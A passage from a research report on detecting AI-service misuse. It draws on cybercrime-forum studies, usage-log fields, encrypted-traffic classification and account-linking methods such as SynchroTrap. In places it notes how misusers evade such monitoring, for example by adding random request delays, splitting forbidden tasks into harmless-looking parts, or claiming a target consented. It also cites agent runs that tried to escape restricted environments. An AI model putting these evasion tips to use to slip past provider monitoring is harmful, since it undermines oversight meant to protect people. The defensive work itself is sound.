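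The researchers had searched for key actors in threads with many posts and positive replies. People who start such threads will tend to have a high h-index, so this apparent replication of the Hackforums result follows partly from how the researchers chose the key actors. The finding also depends on the model. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the h-index ranked 30th of 32 measurements by importance, and the number of posts in the coding section ranked first.

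The study also grouped members by how their activity changed over their first five years, using only the number of posts they made each quarter. Members in one group, the "super-engagers", became steadily more active and then settled at a lower but stable level. Among people with more than 500 posts in the general section, 55 followed this path, and 17 of them were key actors. In the gaming section, 19 of the 89 super-engagers were key actors. These are very high concentrations compared with the forum's base rate of one in a thousand, but they cover fewer than half of the key actors. An analyst can recognise the whole path only after most of the five years have passed. Nobody has shown with these data that super-engagers' activity differs from other members' in the first year.

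Hughes and colleagues checked the vocabulary of the 63 members picked by at least three of their six methods, and confirmed 49 of them. Like the Hackforums research, the study has no later period in which to test the predictions.

### Who gets private messages

Forum members often negotiate in private messages, which outsiders can see only when somebody leaks the forum's database. *Under the Underground* (Overdorf, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) uses three leaks to test whether public activity predicts private contact, specifically whether a public post will lead someone to message its author. It doesn't define key actors. Two of the leaks came from L33tCrew and Carders, German-language forums for trading stolen payment cards, with 18,834 and 8,425 members. The third came from Nulled, an English-language forum that had 599,085 members when its database leaked.

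The public and private networks were very different. Fewer than 5 per cent of users who took part in the same public thread ever communicated with each other in private. Betweenness on Evolution also came from public threads, so it may show how prominent a vendor was but not whom the vendor traded with.

The leaks don't show which message answers which post, so Overdorf and colleagues inferred it from timing. Messages to an author surge in the first hours after a post and then tail off. The researchers modelled this with a curve that adds a fast decline to a slow one:

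f(*x*) = a₁e^(−b₁*x*) + a₂e^(−b₂*x*)

Here *x* is the time since the post, and the four constants come from the leaked data. Every later message to the post's author adds its value of f(*x*) to the post's total, and a post counts as having led to a message if the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, a single message is enough, however late it arrives, so the test is in effect about which users get messages. A high threshold requires messages soon after the post. The labels are rough with either threshold. The researchers read 330 pairs of posts and messages themselves, and in 47 per cent of cases they couldn't decide whether the two were related.

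The design is closer to forecasting than those of the Hackforums and MPGH studies. The researchers trained a model on one to seven weeks of leaked data and tested it on posts from a separate six-week period, in some tests many weeks later. When the training and test posts came from the same forum, the model's AUC was 0.65 to 0.77. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen post that led to a message above one that didn't, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers trained the model on Carders and tested it on L33tCrew, the AUC fell to 0.60, even though the forums were similar and many L33tCrew members had moved to Carders.

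They also report that performance held up over time, with 87 per cent accuracy on L33tCrew after a five-week gap and 81 per cent after forty weeks. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a model that always answered "no" might have done about as well, given that they had set the threshold as high as they could while keeping more than a tenth of posts positive. Two of the measurements are also a post's replies and views. If the leaked database contains only final counts, some of these may have come after the private message that the model was supposed to predict.

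Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026) also studied the Nulled leak in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, using a language model to label the opening posts of threads as benign, grey or criminal. Of the 33,127 people who had started a thread, the most active 9 per cent had 2.25 times the odds of sending a private message, after adjusting for how many threads of each kind they had started. For the same proportional increase in threads, the odds rose most for grey threads, less for criminal ones and least for benign ones.

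About 63 per cent of the people who started threads never started an openly criminal one. Some of them were presumably doing nothing illegal, and others may have been careful in public. Text can therefore be misleading too, because a study that chooses its key actors by what they say openly will tend to miss the careful ones.

### Deals whose contents are hidden

In June 2018, Hackforums began recording deals through a contract system in which one member proposes a deal and another accepts it. From March 2019 it required contracts for all deals. *Turning Up the Dial* (Vu, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) analysed 188,236 contracts from the system's first two years. Members had kept 88 per cent of them private, and the public share fell to around 10 per cent once contracts became compulsory. A private contract hides the goods and the terms but still shows who proposed it, who accepted it, the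 type of deal and its dates, so for most deals only this metadata is visible.

Trade was concentrated. About 5 per cent of users took part in over 70 per cent of contracts, while nearly half of those who proposed or accepted contracts did so only once. The heaviest traders mainly accepted other people's proposals. The most people any one member had contracts with was 5,004. The most people any one member accepted proposals from was 4,992, but no one proposed contracts to more than 587. Counting only proposals would therefore have made some of the market's biggest traders look fairly ordinary.

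It is less clear that these were the most harmful people on the forum. Among completed contracts with public terms, about three quarters involved currency exchange, such as swapping PayPal funds for Bitcoin. Hacking and programming accounted for 450 of the 12,703. Currency exchange can help criminals cash out, but in the regressions for both Hackforums and MPGH, posts about it lowered the odds that someone was a key actor. Ranking Hackforums members by number of deals might therefore produce a list of money changers, whereas the police list contained many people who made or spread malware. The private contracts could have a different mix, and Vu and colleagues note that sellers were especially likely to hide their terms.

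The concentration was also measured after the fact, over two years of trading. The researchers identified the top 5 per cent of members separately for each month, so the group could change from one month to the next. To forecast from deal counts, an analyst would need to know how many of one month's heavy traders were still trading heavily later.

### What text adds on the same data

Two of these studies let us compare methods with and without text on the same users or posts. Overdorf and colleagues ran their model on the words of posts, on context (time, replies, views, reputation and network position), and on both. The model worked best with both, almost as well with words alone, and clearly worse with context alone.

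But when they ranked measurements one at a time, the most informative were mostly context: the author's position in the public network, the number of replies and views, and how long the author had been on the forum. They explain that words did better as a group because there were thousands of word measurements and only a handful of context ones. On Carders and Nulled, context also did better when the threshold was zero, which tests which users attract messages. This is somewhat encouraging for scoring accounts without judging individual posts.

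In *EUREKHA*, Amadou, Motii and colleagues (2024) studied 5,500 Hackforums users, 794 of whom they had labelled as key hackers. Their system describes each user in a passage of text containing the username, post counts, reputation, the threads the user started and a summary of the user's replies. BERT, a language model that the researchers trained further on these passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers. A second model combines those numbers with a network of who replied to, quoted or made contracts with whom.

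The scores below are accuracy and F1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged users who are key hackers, and is high only if both are high.

| What the method used | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Links between users, posts and replies, without text (KADetector, an older system) | 0.884 | 0.729 |
| Links plus user attributes and simpler text processing (iDetective, also older) | 0.907 | 0.775 |
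| BERT on the user's passage, without the network | 0.950 | 0.843 |
| BERT and the network together | 0.955 | 0.870 |

The accuracy figures make all four methods look better than they are, since labeling nobody a key hacker would have scored 0.856. The best system's F1 is 0.141 higher than that of the system without text, while adding the network to BERT raised F1 by only 0.027. The detail of the text also mattered, as BERT's F1 fell from 0.844 to 0.725 when the researchers replaced users' threads with short summaries of their topics.

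These results probably overstate how much text helps. KADetector dates from 2018 and uses a different method, so some of its deficit may come from its age. The BERT passage also contains post counts and reputation, which are not content. Most importantly, the labels came from people reading posts, which gives an advantage to a model that also reads them. Amadou and colleagues shortlisted 1,600 users with criteria that included activity, reputation and hacking keywords, then spent two months reading posts to decide who belonged. The shortlist favoured active users, which would have helped the methods without text, but the final decision was based on content.

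Even so, the whole gap would be hard to explain away. The network adds little if an analyst can read the posts. Without the posts, an F1 of 0.729 is still far better than chance in this sample, where one user in seven was a key hacker. All of these methods would have much lower precision in the larger group that Pastrana and colleagues studied, where only about one member in 2,200 was a known key actor.

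Text and structure may also work best together on forums that a model hasn't seen. In *A Hacker-Centric Perspective to Empower Cyber Defense*, Marin (2020) trained models to identify the members with the highest reputation on one of three dark-web forums, then tested them on the others. The forums had between 2,495 and 4,380 users. Combining content, network position and seniority identified these members up to 17 per cent more precisely than any one of the three alone. Reputation is a convenient target because the forum supplies it, but it reflects the opinions of other members, who may value helpfulness as much as criminal skill.

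### The busy and the skilled

Another objection to activity measures is that they may find people who post a lot and overlook those who can do real damage. Ruellan, Labrèche and Paquet-Clouston (2024), in *Identifying Key Expert Actors in Cybercrime Forums Based on their Technical Expertise*, argue that earlier work neglected technical expertise. From 124 forums, they collected posts that mention a software vulnerability by its official number. They then linked each vulnerability to the types of attack that exploit it, using a public catalogue that rates the skill each attack requires as low, medium or high.

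The researchers removed people with fewer than four such posts, which left 359. They grouped these people by skill, by how consistently they kept to one family of attacks, and by how many such posts they made per day. The researchers regard only 14 of them, or 4 per cent, as experts. These 14 scored high on both skill and consistency, were active for 159 days on average, and posted about once every three or four days. Another 86 had equally high skill scores but ranged over many kinds of attack and posted only about once every eight days. The five most frequent posters made more than ten posts a day, had lower skill scores, and were active for a single day.

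A ranking by posting rate would therefore have put the experts well down the list. It would have put amateurs near the top, along with another 21 people who posted about five times a day and scored high on both skill and commitment, though they too were active for only one day. Ruellan and colleagues describe the 14 experts as active and senior members, in line with earlier research, so the evidence counts against posts per day more than against activity measures in general. The study had no data on replies, so it couldn't test the h-index or betweenness, which depend on how other people respond.

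The skill score is also indirect, because mentioning a vulnerability that takes skill to exploit doesn't prove that someone can exploit it. The researchers accept that some members they classed as skilled may be security analysts or undercover investigators. But the general worry seems right, because studies that define key actors by popularity or sales can't show whether their signals find skilled attackers. Nothing here suggests a way to measure skill without reading content.

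### The signals compared

Researchers tested content-free signals against a later outcome in only two of the cases here, the Evolution forum data and the private-message study, and both tests have weaknesses.

| Signal | Where researchers studied it | Content-free? | Later outcome or present one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic engagement and betweenness | Evolution | Yes | Later sales, though mostly by vendors who were already successful |
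| h-index | Hackforums, MPGH | Yes | Present |
| Posts in each section | Hackforums, MPGH | Partly: nobody reads the post, but the section reveals its subject | Present |
| Reputation | Hackforums, MPGH | Yes, though it reflects the views of people who read the posts | Present |
| Rise and fall in posting over five years | MPGH | Yes, within a chosen section | Present |
| Links to several known key actors | Hackforums, MPGH | Yes, but it needs a list of known key actors | Present |
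| Replies, views, time on forum and network position | L33tCrew, Carders, Nulled | Yes | Later private messages, though some replies and views may have come afterwards |
| Number of deals and trading partners | Hackforums contracts | Yes | Present |
| Words in posts | L33tCrew, Carders, Nulled | No | Later private messages |
| Text of threads and replies, with or without a network | Hackforums (*EUREKHA*) | No | Present |
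| Vulnerabilities a person mentions | 124 forums | No | Present |

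## Which forum signals carry over to an AI account's usage log

On a forum, researchers could rank people by how others reacted to them. An AI provider's usage log records each account's requests, connections and payments, none of which involves another user. The log therefore has no counterpart to topic engagement and betweenness, the two best measures on Evolution. Several other forum signals do have counterparts, but these often mean something different.

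| Forum signal | Nearest counterpart in a usage log | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Post activity | Requests and tokens | Nobody else sees them, so they can't build a reputation |
| Topics started | New conversations or agent runs | Many API requests stand alone, so the count depends on how the customer wrote its software |
| Topic engagement, h-index | None | No other user can reply |
| In-degree, closeness, betweenness, PageRank | None | The log contains no network of users |
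| Reputation | None | The provider has a payment record, but no opinions from other users |
| Posts in each section | Choice of model and tools | Much vaguer about the subject |
| Time on the forum | Account age | An old account probably reassures more than it alarms |
| Rise and fall in posting | Rise and fall in requests | A company launching a product produces the same curve |
| Number of deals and trading partners | None | The provider is the only trading partner in the log |
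| Links to known key actors | Payment cards, devices or addresses shared with banned accounts | Shows common control or a shared office, where a forum link shows a conversation |

### Influence needs an audience

Boekhout and colleagues chose each measure for what it might show about a vendor's standing with buyers. They treat in-degree as a rough count of the people who have seen a vendor's posts, and closeness as a sign of how easily the vendor can reach the whole forum. They also cite Duxbury and Haynie, who found that trustworthiness was a better predictor of buyers' choice of vendor than price or range of goods.

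There was reason to expect a busy forum poster to sell more, because buyers had noticed the name. That reason does not apply to an AI account's request count. A person who uses a model to write ransomware or sort stolen files has no audience on the AI service, because the customers and victims are elsewhere, and can work entirely alone.

A forum record and a usage log can also rank the same person very differently. Someone might need only a few hundred requests to write a piece of malware and then sell a thousand copies of it on a forum. This person would rank near the top by sales but somewhere in the middle by tokens. An ordinary API account has no equivalent of topic engagement, though on services that let customers publish their own chatbots, a count of other people's visits would be a little like it.

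Volume still matters, because a heavy misuser by definition uses the model a lot. Low volume can therefore rule accounts out. An account that has sent only twelve requests can't be a heavy misuser unless it belongs to a larger group. But most of a provider's busiest accounts are presumably businesses that have built the model into a product. Since busy accounts tend to stay busy, a score based on volume might predict next month's volume very well without separating misuse from ordinary business use. The Evolution forecasts had a similar weakness, as most of the future top vendors they identified were already selling a lot.

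Account age is harder to interpret. On forums, experienced members were more likely to matter. On an AI service, the relationship may well be reversed, because a banned user has to open a new account to return. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) examines age and similar measurements on social media, and finds that behaviour alone is enough to detect bots on a current benchmark, even when the bots' posts are realistically rewritten. An operator can easily change future posts but can't alter the platform's record of when an account opened.

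That advantage has limits. Operators can buy old accounts, let their own accounts age before using them, or steal accounts from real people. The paper suggests that defenders look for a sudden change in behaviour to detect stolen accounts. An AI provider could do the same, but a legitimate customer's behaviour also changes suddenly when the customer hires a programmer or switches on a new feature. Some of the social media measurements, such as the ratio of friends to followers, don't exist on an AI service.

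### What an AI log adds

The provider has measurements that forum researchers lacked. In its documentation on API data controls, OpenAI separates customer content from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. Its rules on where customer content may be stored don't cover system data.

OpenAI's list surprisingly includes the structured output schema, a template in which a customer specifies the fields that an answer must contain so that software can read it. The customer usually writes the field names, so a schema with fields named "victim", "annual revenue" and "ransom demand" would reveal a good deal about the work. A provider that wants a strictly content-free score would have to leave schemas out, even though OpenAI groups them with the billing data.

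The next table lists the main fields. "Sealed" means sealed hardware with a known customer, and "anonymous" means the strictest grade. The interpretations of the fields are judgements, since none of the forum studies tested them.

| Field | What it could indicate | Legitimate users who look the same | Where it survives | Strictly content-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and regularity | Automation; working hours that don't fit the stated country | Overnight jobs, monitoring software, firms with staff abroad | ZDR and sealed | Yes as hourly totals; doubtful when recorded packet by packet |
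| Parallel sessions | Work on many targets at once, or resale of access | Teams of coding agents, universities, resellers | ZDR and sealed | Yes |
| Input and output lengths | Long inputs with short outputs suggest sorting documents, perhaps stolen ones; the reverse suggests bulk writing, perhaps of scam messages | Law firms reviewing contracts, marketing agencies | ZDR; sealed if the software reports them, otherwise as a rough guess | Partly: lengths depend on the text |
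| Model choice | A search for the most capable model, or the one that refuses least | Anyone comparing quality and price | ZDR; sealed if the provider has to direct requests to the right model | Yes |
| Tool calls | Automated searching, scanning or running of code | Software developers, researchers | ZDR; sealed for calls that leave the machine; anonymous without the account | The count is partly so; search queries are text |
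| Rate-limit hits | Haste, or an attempt to extract as much as possible before a ban | Growing companies, software with a faulty retry loop | ZDR and sealed; anonymous only as requests for more credentials | Yes |
| Refusals and safety flags | Repeated attempts to get forbidden help | Security researchers, novelists, content moderators | ZDR; sealed only if the software reports them | No |
| Failed payments | Someone trying out stolen cards | People with expired cards or cautious banks | All three, but in the anonymous grade not tied to requests | Yes |
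| Sign-up details | A throwaway identity, or a return after a ban | Freelancers, new companies, people who use a VPN for privacy | All three, at sign-up | Yes, though they are personal data |

Regularity is an easy signal to compute and an easy one to defeat. The provider divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's requests by the mean gap. A script that sends a request every sixty seconds scores close to 0, and requests that arrive independently at a steady average rate score about 1. A person who asks ten questions in a few minutes and then goes to lunch scores well above 1.

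A low score therefore shows that an account runs a simple script, but many legitimate customers run simple scripts too. An operator can avoid a low score by adding random delays with a line of code, which raises the score to about 1, the same as for a company chatbot with thousands of independent visitors.

Sign-up details and failed payments remain available in every grade. They also arrive before most of the misuse, which makes them useful for a forecast. Their weakness is that they describe a customer's paperwork rather than its conduct. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, compares identity checks on customers who train models with checks on customers who use finished ones. A company that rents computers to train a model is usually large and commits to a long job, so its supplier can check it thoroughly. Checks on customers of a finished model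 have to handle large numbers of small requests, often written by software.

Ansari also judges that the available mechanisms work only against users of low to medium capability, which seems right for most of the fields in the table. A careless fraudster will use a stolen card and a fixed script, while a well-funded group can register a company, pay on time and copy the working hours of the country it claims to be in.

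### Counts that come from reading

Refusal counts and safety flags contain no words from a prompt, but a model or classifier has to read prompts to produce them. OpenAI's documentation puts classifier outputs in their own category, as metadata "derived from" customer content.

Providers that offer ZDR still keep these signals. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under such agreements to enforce its usage policy. For its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic's *Zero data retention* adds that the company may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if the session is flagged for a violation. A flag can therefore move a session out of the private grade. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, describes a search for recurring content or behaviour that suggests misuse. The first component it lists is a classifier that reads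 prompts and answers.

Of the fields in the table, refusals are probably the most directly connected to misuse. A provider should still divide them by the number of requests, so that customers don't look worse just because they send more. Even this rate is ambiguous. A moderation company that pastes in abusive messages all day will have a high rate, while an attacker can lower theirs by learning to split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. The rate also changes whenever the provider makes a model stricter, so a rise across many accounts at once may have nothing to do with the customers.

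Other fields depend on what the prompts contain, even though nobody has to read them. Many services charge less when the start of a prompt matches one they processed recently, and the count of these cached tokens shows how much prompts repeat one another. Software has to compare the prompts to produce that count. A tool call such as a search also depends on content, because the model processes the request before selecting the tool.

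If the software on sealed hardware doesn't report these counts, the provider might still guess some of them. Refusals are often short, so a run of unusually short encrypted answers could be a sign that the model is refusing requests. Researchers now study whether outsiders can learn more than this from the size and timing of encrypted traffic.

### What the size and timing of encrypted traffic reveal

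Most chatbots send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but adds only a fixed amount to the length of each piece, so someone watching the connection can record the sequence of sizes and the pauses between them. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this sequence reveals a conversation's topic.

The two Microsoft researchers took 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models from the main providers. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and pauses, holding out a fifth of the money-laundering phrasings for testing so that a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising particular questions.

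They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent, and guessing would have scored about 50 here. The best classifier reached at least 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest result was 71 per cent, for one of Amazon's models. For most models, sizes mattered more than timing.

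McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For the same 17 models, they report 100 per cent precision when catching a fifth of the target conversations, though they acknowledge that this figure needs caution. Several models drop to 10.5 per cent precision when the classifier has to catch half, which is exactly what one false alarm among about 2,340 background questions would produce. So "100 per cent" apparently means no false alarms in a test of about that size, which is far too small to establish how many there would be in 10,000 conversations. The test also covered only one topic, and its background was single questions from one source.

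The experiment does show that topic leaks through encryption, as other research has found. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct 27 per cent of responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used broader categories, closer to what an account score would need. They sent 60 prompts to ten models, 100 times each. The prompts fell into six types: summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests.

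A classifier given only the encrypted request, which mostly reveals its length, identified the type of work correctly 52 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent by chance. Given only the encrypted answer, it was right 67 per cent of the time on prompts that were not in its training data. A provider that records the input and output length of each request therefore has some information about the type of work.

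Finding misuse this way would be much harder. In the pooled results, the classifier caught 71 per cent of adversarial requests, and 66 per cent of the requests it flagged were adversarial. But one in six of all the requests was adversarial. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of the others. At the same error rates, if only one request in a thousand were adversarial, about 99 in every 100 flags would be wrong.

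An account sends many requests, which should make it easier to classify than a single request. If the classifier flags 70 per cent of one account's requests and 7 per cent of another's, the difference will be obvious after a few dozen. But this works only if the errors aren't concentrated in particular accounts. A customer whose ordinary prompts happen to produce answers with a rhythm the classifier associates with misuse will trigger the same false alarm thousands of times. The adversarial category also consisted of only ten prompts, too few to represent the ways people misuse a model.

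Providers can blur the pattern by adding random padding, sending several tokens together or inserting dummy packets. OpenAI and Microsoft added padding after McDonald and Bar Or warned them. On models where these defences worked poorly, each defence lowered the score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. For most of the models McDonald and Bar Or tested, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk.

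These defences protect users from an internet company or government that monitors the connection. With sealed hardware, the AI provider is in much the same position as these observers, except that it also knows which account the traffic belongs to. If the sealed software doesn't disguise its answers, the provider could classify each customer's topics without decrypting a message. Under ZDR it doesn't need to do this, and in the anonymous grade it might learn the topic but not the account.

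"Content-free" therefore means that a provider obtains a signal without reading the content, but the signal may still reveal something about it. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, a 2026 paper on using timing to find API keys run by the same workers, also acknowledges that timing and content are not independent.

How much a signal reveals depends largely on how finely the provider records it. A daily token total combines thousands of requests and reveals little about any one of them, but a log of every packet's size and arrival time can reveal almost as much as a list of topics. A customer who bought a service that can't read their prompts would reasonably object to a score built from a packet log, even if no one had read the prompts themselves. A provider can avoid this problem by keeping only hourly or daily totals, but the score will be weaker.

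### Two accounts with nearly the same log

The following example is invented. One account belongs to a penetration-testing firm, which companies pay to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The other belongs to an extortion group, which breaks into networks, steals files and demands money. Both use AI agents to scan systems, look for flaws and write code that exploits them. Over thirty days, the provider records this:

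| Measurement | Penetration-testing firm | Extortion group |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | 7 months | 5 months |
| Payment | Company card, no failures | Company card, one failure |
| Requests | 41,200 | 38,900 |
| Median input and output, in tokens | 6,100 and 850 | 5,800 and 900 |
| Busiest hours at the targets | 19:00 to 03:00 | 20:00 to 04:00 |
| Most sessions at once | 24 | 30 |
| Tool calls per request | 3.1 | 2.9 |
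| Rate-limit hits | 212 | 187 |
| Refusals per 1,000 requests | 14 | 11 |

Both work at night, the firm because its clients don't want their systems to fail during office hours and the group because fewer people are watching. The firm has the higher refusal rate, perhaps because its staff describe their work openly, so a provider that ranked accounts by refusals would rank the firm above the group.

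Only the firm has permission from its targets, through a signed contract with each one, and no field in the log records that. Reading the prompts would help, especially once the group began drafting ransom notes, but it wouldn't always be enough to tell the two apart, since a criminal can tell the model that the target has agreed to a test.

The two logs might differ after a break-in, when the extortion group has to sort a mass of stolen documents, which means long inputs and short outputs, while the firm writes a report. But the firm may also feed in thousands of configuration files. If the provider serves fifty such firms for every extortion group, and a pattern is five times as common among the groups, finding that pattern raises the chance that an account belongs to a group from 1 in 51 to 1 in 11, so most accounts with the pattern would still belong to legitimate firms.

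Experiments with AI agents partly support this pessimism. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the encrypted traffic of 3,114 agent runs. Most were ordinary tasks, such as writing code or answering questions, and 416 were cybersecurity misuse: attacking a website, writing malicious code or trying to escape from a restricted environment. They then tested 13 existing traffic analysis methods on 209 runs, 20 of them malicious.

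All 13 methods classified more than 90 per cent of runs correctly, but a method that called every run harmless would have done the same. Seven caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless ones. Attacks on websites were the easiest to detect, because scanning a site produces distinctive traffic. Four methods caught nearly all of the website attacks but none of the other two kinds of malicious run. Traffic from malicious coding looks much like traffic from any other coding.

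Even the successes are less useful to a provider than they appear, because Li and colleagues recorded traffic at the user's end, including the agent's connections to the website under attack. When an agent runs on the customer's own computer, the provider sees only the calls to the model. Accuracy in telling the five types of task apart rose by 5.6 percentage points on average when the researchers used those calls alone. They don't report the same test for separating malicious runs from harmless ones.

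The website attacks also targeted Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure site for practising hacking, and the harmless tasks included no authorised security testing. The methods therefore learned to tell hacking from office work, so both accounts in the example would trigger them.

### A deployed account model: age prediction

No provider appears to have published the accuracy of a misuse score built from account behaviour. The nearest public case is OpenAI's model for guessing whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the model's signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the person gave. All except the stated age would fit in the table of log fields.

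However, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the model may also consider the general topics a person talks about. OpenAI hasn't said how much worse the predictions would be without those topics, so the model's results can't show how well behaviour alone predicts age.

ChatGPT's age detection has had mixed results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, the system at times mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. With some 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. The system recognised the other 88 per cent or so, but that rate is hard to judge without knowing how many adults it mistook for minors, and the article gives no figure for that. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode,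 some of whom felt that the process for correcting the mistake invaded their privacy.

An outside test was less favourable. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the children's media charity Common Sense Media in October 2026, describes test accounts that the institute's staff registered as adults. None switched to teen mode over many days, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. This doesn't contradict the 88 per cent, because testers who type prepared prompts don't behave like real teenagers, and the model may need a longer history. But it suggests that new accounts can go unnoticed for a while, which would matter for a misuser who plans to keep an account for only a week.

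Predicting age is also easier than predicting heavy misuse. Minors make up perhaps a tenth of ChatGPT's users, while heavy misusers are surely far rarer. Heavy misusers lack the shared routine that school hours and holidays give teenagers, and unlike most teenagers, they have a strong reason to imitate other customers.

OpenAI can also correct mistaken age predictions. An adult wrongly classed as a minor can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company, and OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Each check gives OpenAI a confirmed answer to compare with its prediction, although the people who verify aren't a random sample. The penetration-testing firm has no document that proves what it will do with the AI model next month. It could show that it is a registered company with real clients, but a front company set up by the extortion group might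 be able to show the same.

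## Linking accounts and spotting bulk abuse

The penetration-testing firm and the extortion group had almost identical logs when the provider looked at one account at a time. Comparing accounts gives the provider more evidence. If the extortion group had spread its 38,900 monthly requests over 200 accounts, each would have sent fewer than 200, too few to attract attention. But those accounts would probably have shared something, such as a payment card, a device or a daily schedule. A provider that notices this can add their requests together and judge the operator by the total.

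Users of an AI service never interact with each other, so the provider has to build a network of accounts from other data. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method in which an analyst picks some trace of behaviour, links the accounts that share it, and looks for groups that are probably coordinated. The method doesn't need a list of known offenders to learn from.

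### What can join two accounts

A shared payment card is strong evidence of a common operator, although one company card may pay for thirty employees. A shared device is nearly as strong. A shared network address is much weaker, because a whole university can use one. In general, the fewer accounts share an item, the stronger the link. Sign-up patterns combine similarities that mean little separately, such as forty accounts opened within an hour with email addresses from the same obscure domain. Accounts can also be linked because they send requests at the same times day after day, which can work even when the operator has avoided the other links.

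If the service uses anonymous credentials, the provider can still compare accounts by their cards, their sign-ups and the times when they collect new credentials. Two hundred accounts that always run out of credentials within the same few minutes would look connected.

### A linking algorithm and six accounts

SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook deployed on its own site and on Instagram, looks for accounts that use or target the same things at around the same times. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the whole procedure except for Facebook's settings. The input is a list of records, each with an account, a time and a "constraint". The constraint is either something the attacker has a limited supply of, such as network addresses, or something the attacker has to target, such as a page that a client wants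 people to like.

In this invented example, the constraint is the network address and each record is the start of a session on an AI service:

| Account | Address | Sessions started on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | 01:00, 03:00, 05:00, 07:00 |
| B | X | 01:05, 03:04, 05:08, 09:00 |
| C | X | 03:06, 05:02, 09:07, 11:00 |
| D | X | 02:00, 06:00, 12:30, 20:00 |
| E | Y | 09:00, 11:05, 14:00, 16:00 |
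| F | Y | 09:03, 11:00, 15:00, 18:00 |

One operator runs accounts A, B and C through a VPN whose IP address is X. Account D belongs to an unrelated customer of the same VPN. Accounts E and F belong to two students at a university whose IP address is Y.

The first step is to find matches. Two sessions match if they come from the same address and start no more than ten minutes apart. A and B have three matches, at about one, three and five o'clock. B and E both start a session at exactly nine, but these don't match because their addresses differ.

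The second step turns matches into a similarity between 0 and 1, called the Jaccard similarity. If two accounts have *n*₁ and *n*₂ sessions and *m* matches, it is

J = *m* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *m*)

A and B score 3 / (4 + 4 − 3) = 0.6, as do B and C. A and C have only two matches and score 2/6, or 0.33, and so do the two students. Every other pair scores 0.

The third step links each pair that scores at least 0.5, which joins A to B and B to C. The last step groups accounts connected by a chain of links, so A, B and C form one cluster and D, E and F are left on their own. A and C aren't similar enough for a direct link, but they share a cluster because both resemble B. A threshold of 0.3 would have linked A and C directly, but it would also have linked the students.

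SynchroTrap compares accounts over a longer period, such as a week, which makes coincidences far less likely. Suppose 2,000 people share a university's address and each starts four sessions at random times in an eight-hour day. Any two of them have about a 0.6 per cent chance of scoring 0.5 or more, so each person would have about a dozen accidental links, enough to chain nearly everyone into one cluster. Over five such days, a pair needs at least 14 matches out of 20 to reach that score, and the expected number of accidental links among all two million pairs is well below one.

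Facebook also discarded small clusters. Its security team set the minimum at 200 accounts after finding that almost every account in larger clusters was malicious. An AI provider would probably need a lower minimum, since 50 accounts could do a great deal of harm.

Accounts that act in step are weaker evidence of abuse on an AI service than on a social network, where several hundred accounts liking the same page together are suspicious in themselves. If a company ran 300 accounts on an AI service from one scheduling program, they would form a perfect cluster without breaking any rule. Linking therefore helps the provider decide which accounts to count together, but the provider needs some other reason to suspect the group, such as a member account it has already banned for misuse.

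### Facebook's two systems

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook ran it on five kinds of activity:

| Activity | Constraint | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in manual checks | Accounts that other systems had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 555,000 |
| Following on Instagram | Account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 523,000 |
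| Installing apps | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | No earlier system |
| Uploading photos | Network address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | No earlier system |
| Logging in | Network address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 552,000 |

Detecting abuse from logins is the closest precedent for an AI service, because logging in involves no page or person that the accounts all target. At Facebook, the IP address and timing of logins were enough to identify over half a million abusive accounts, 98 per cent of which its other systems had missed.

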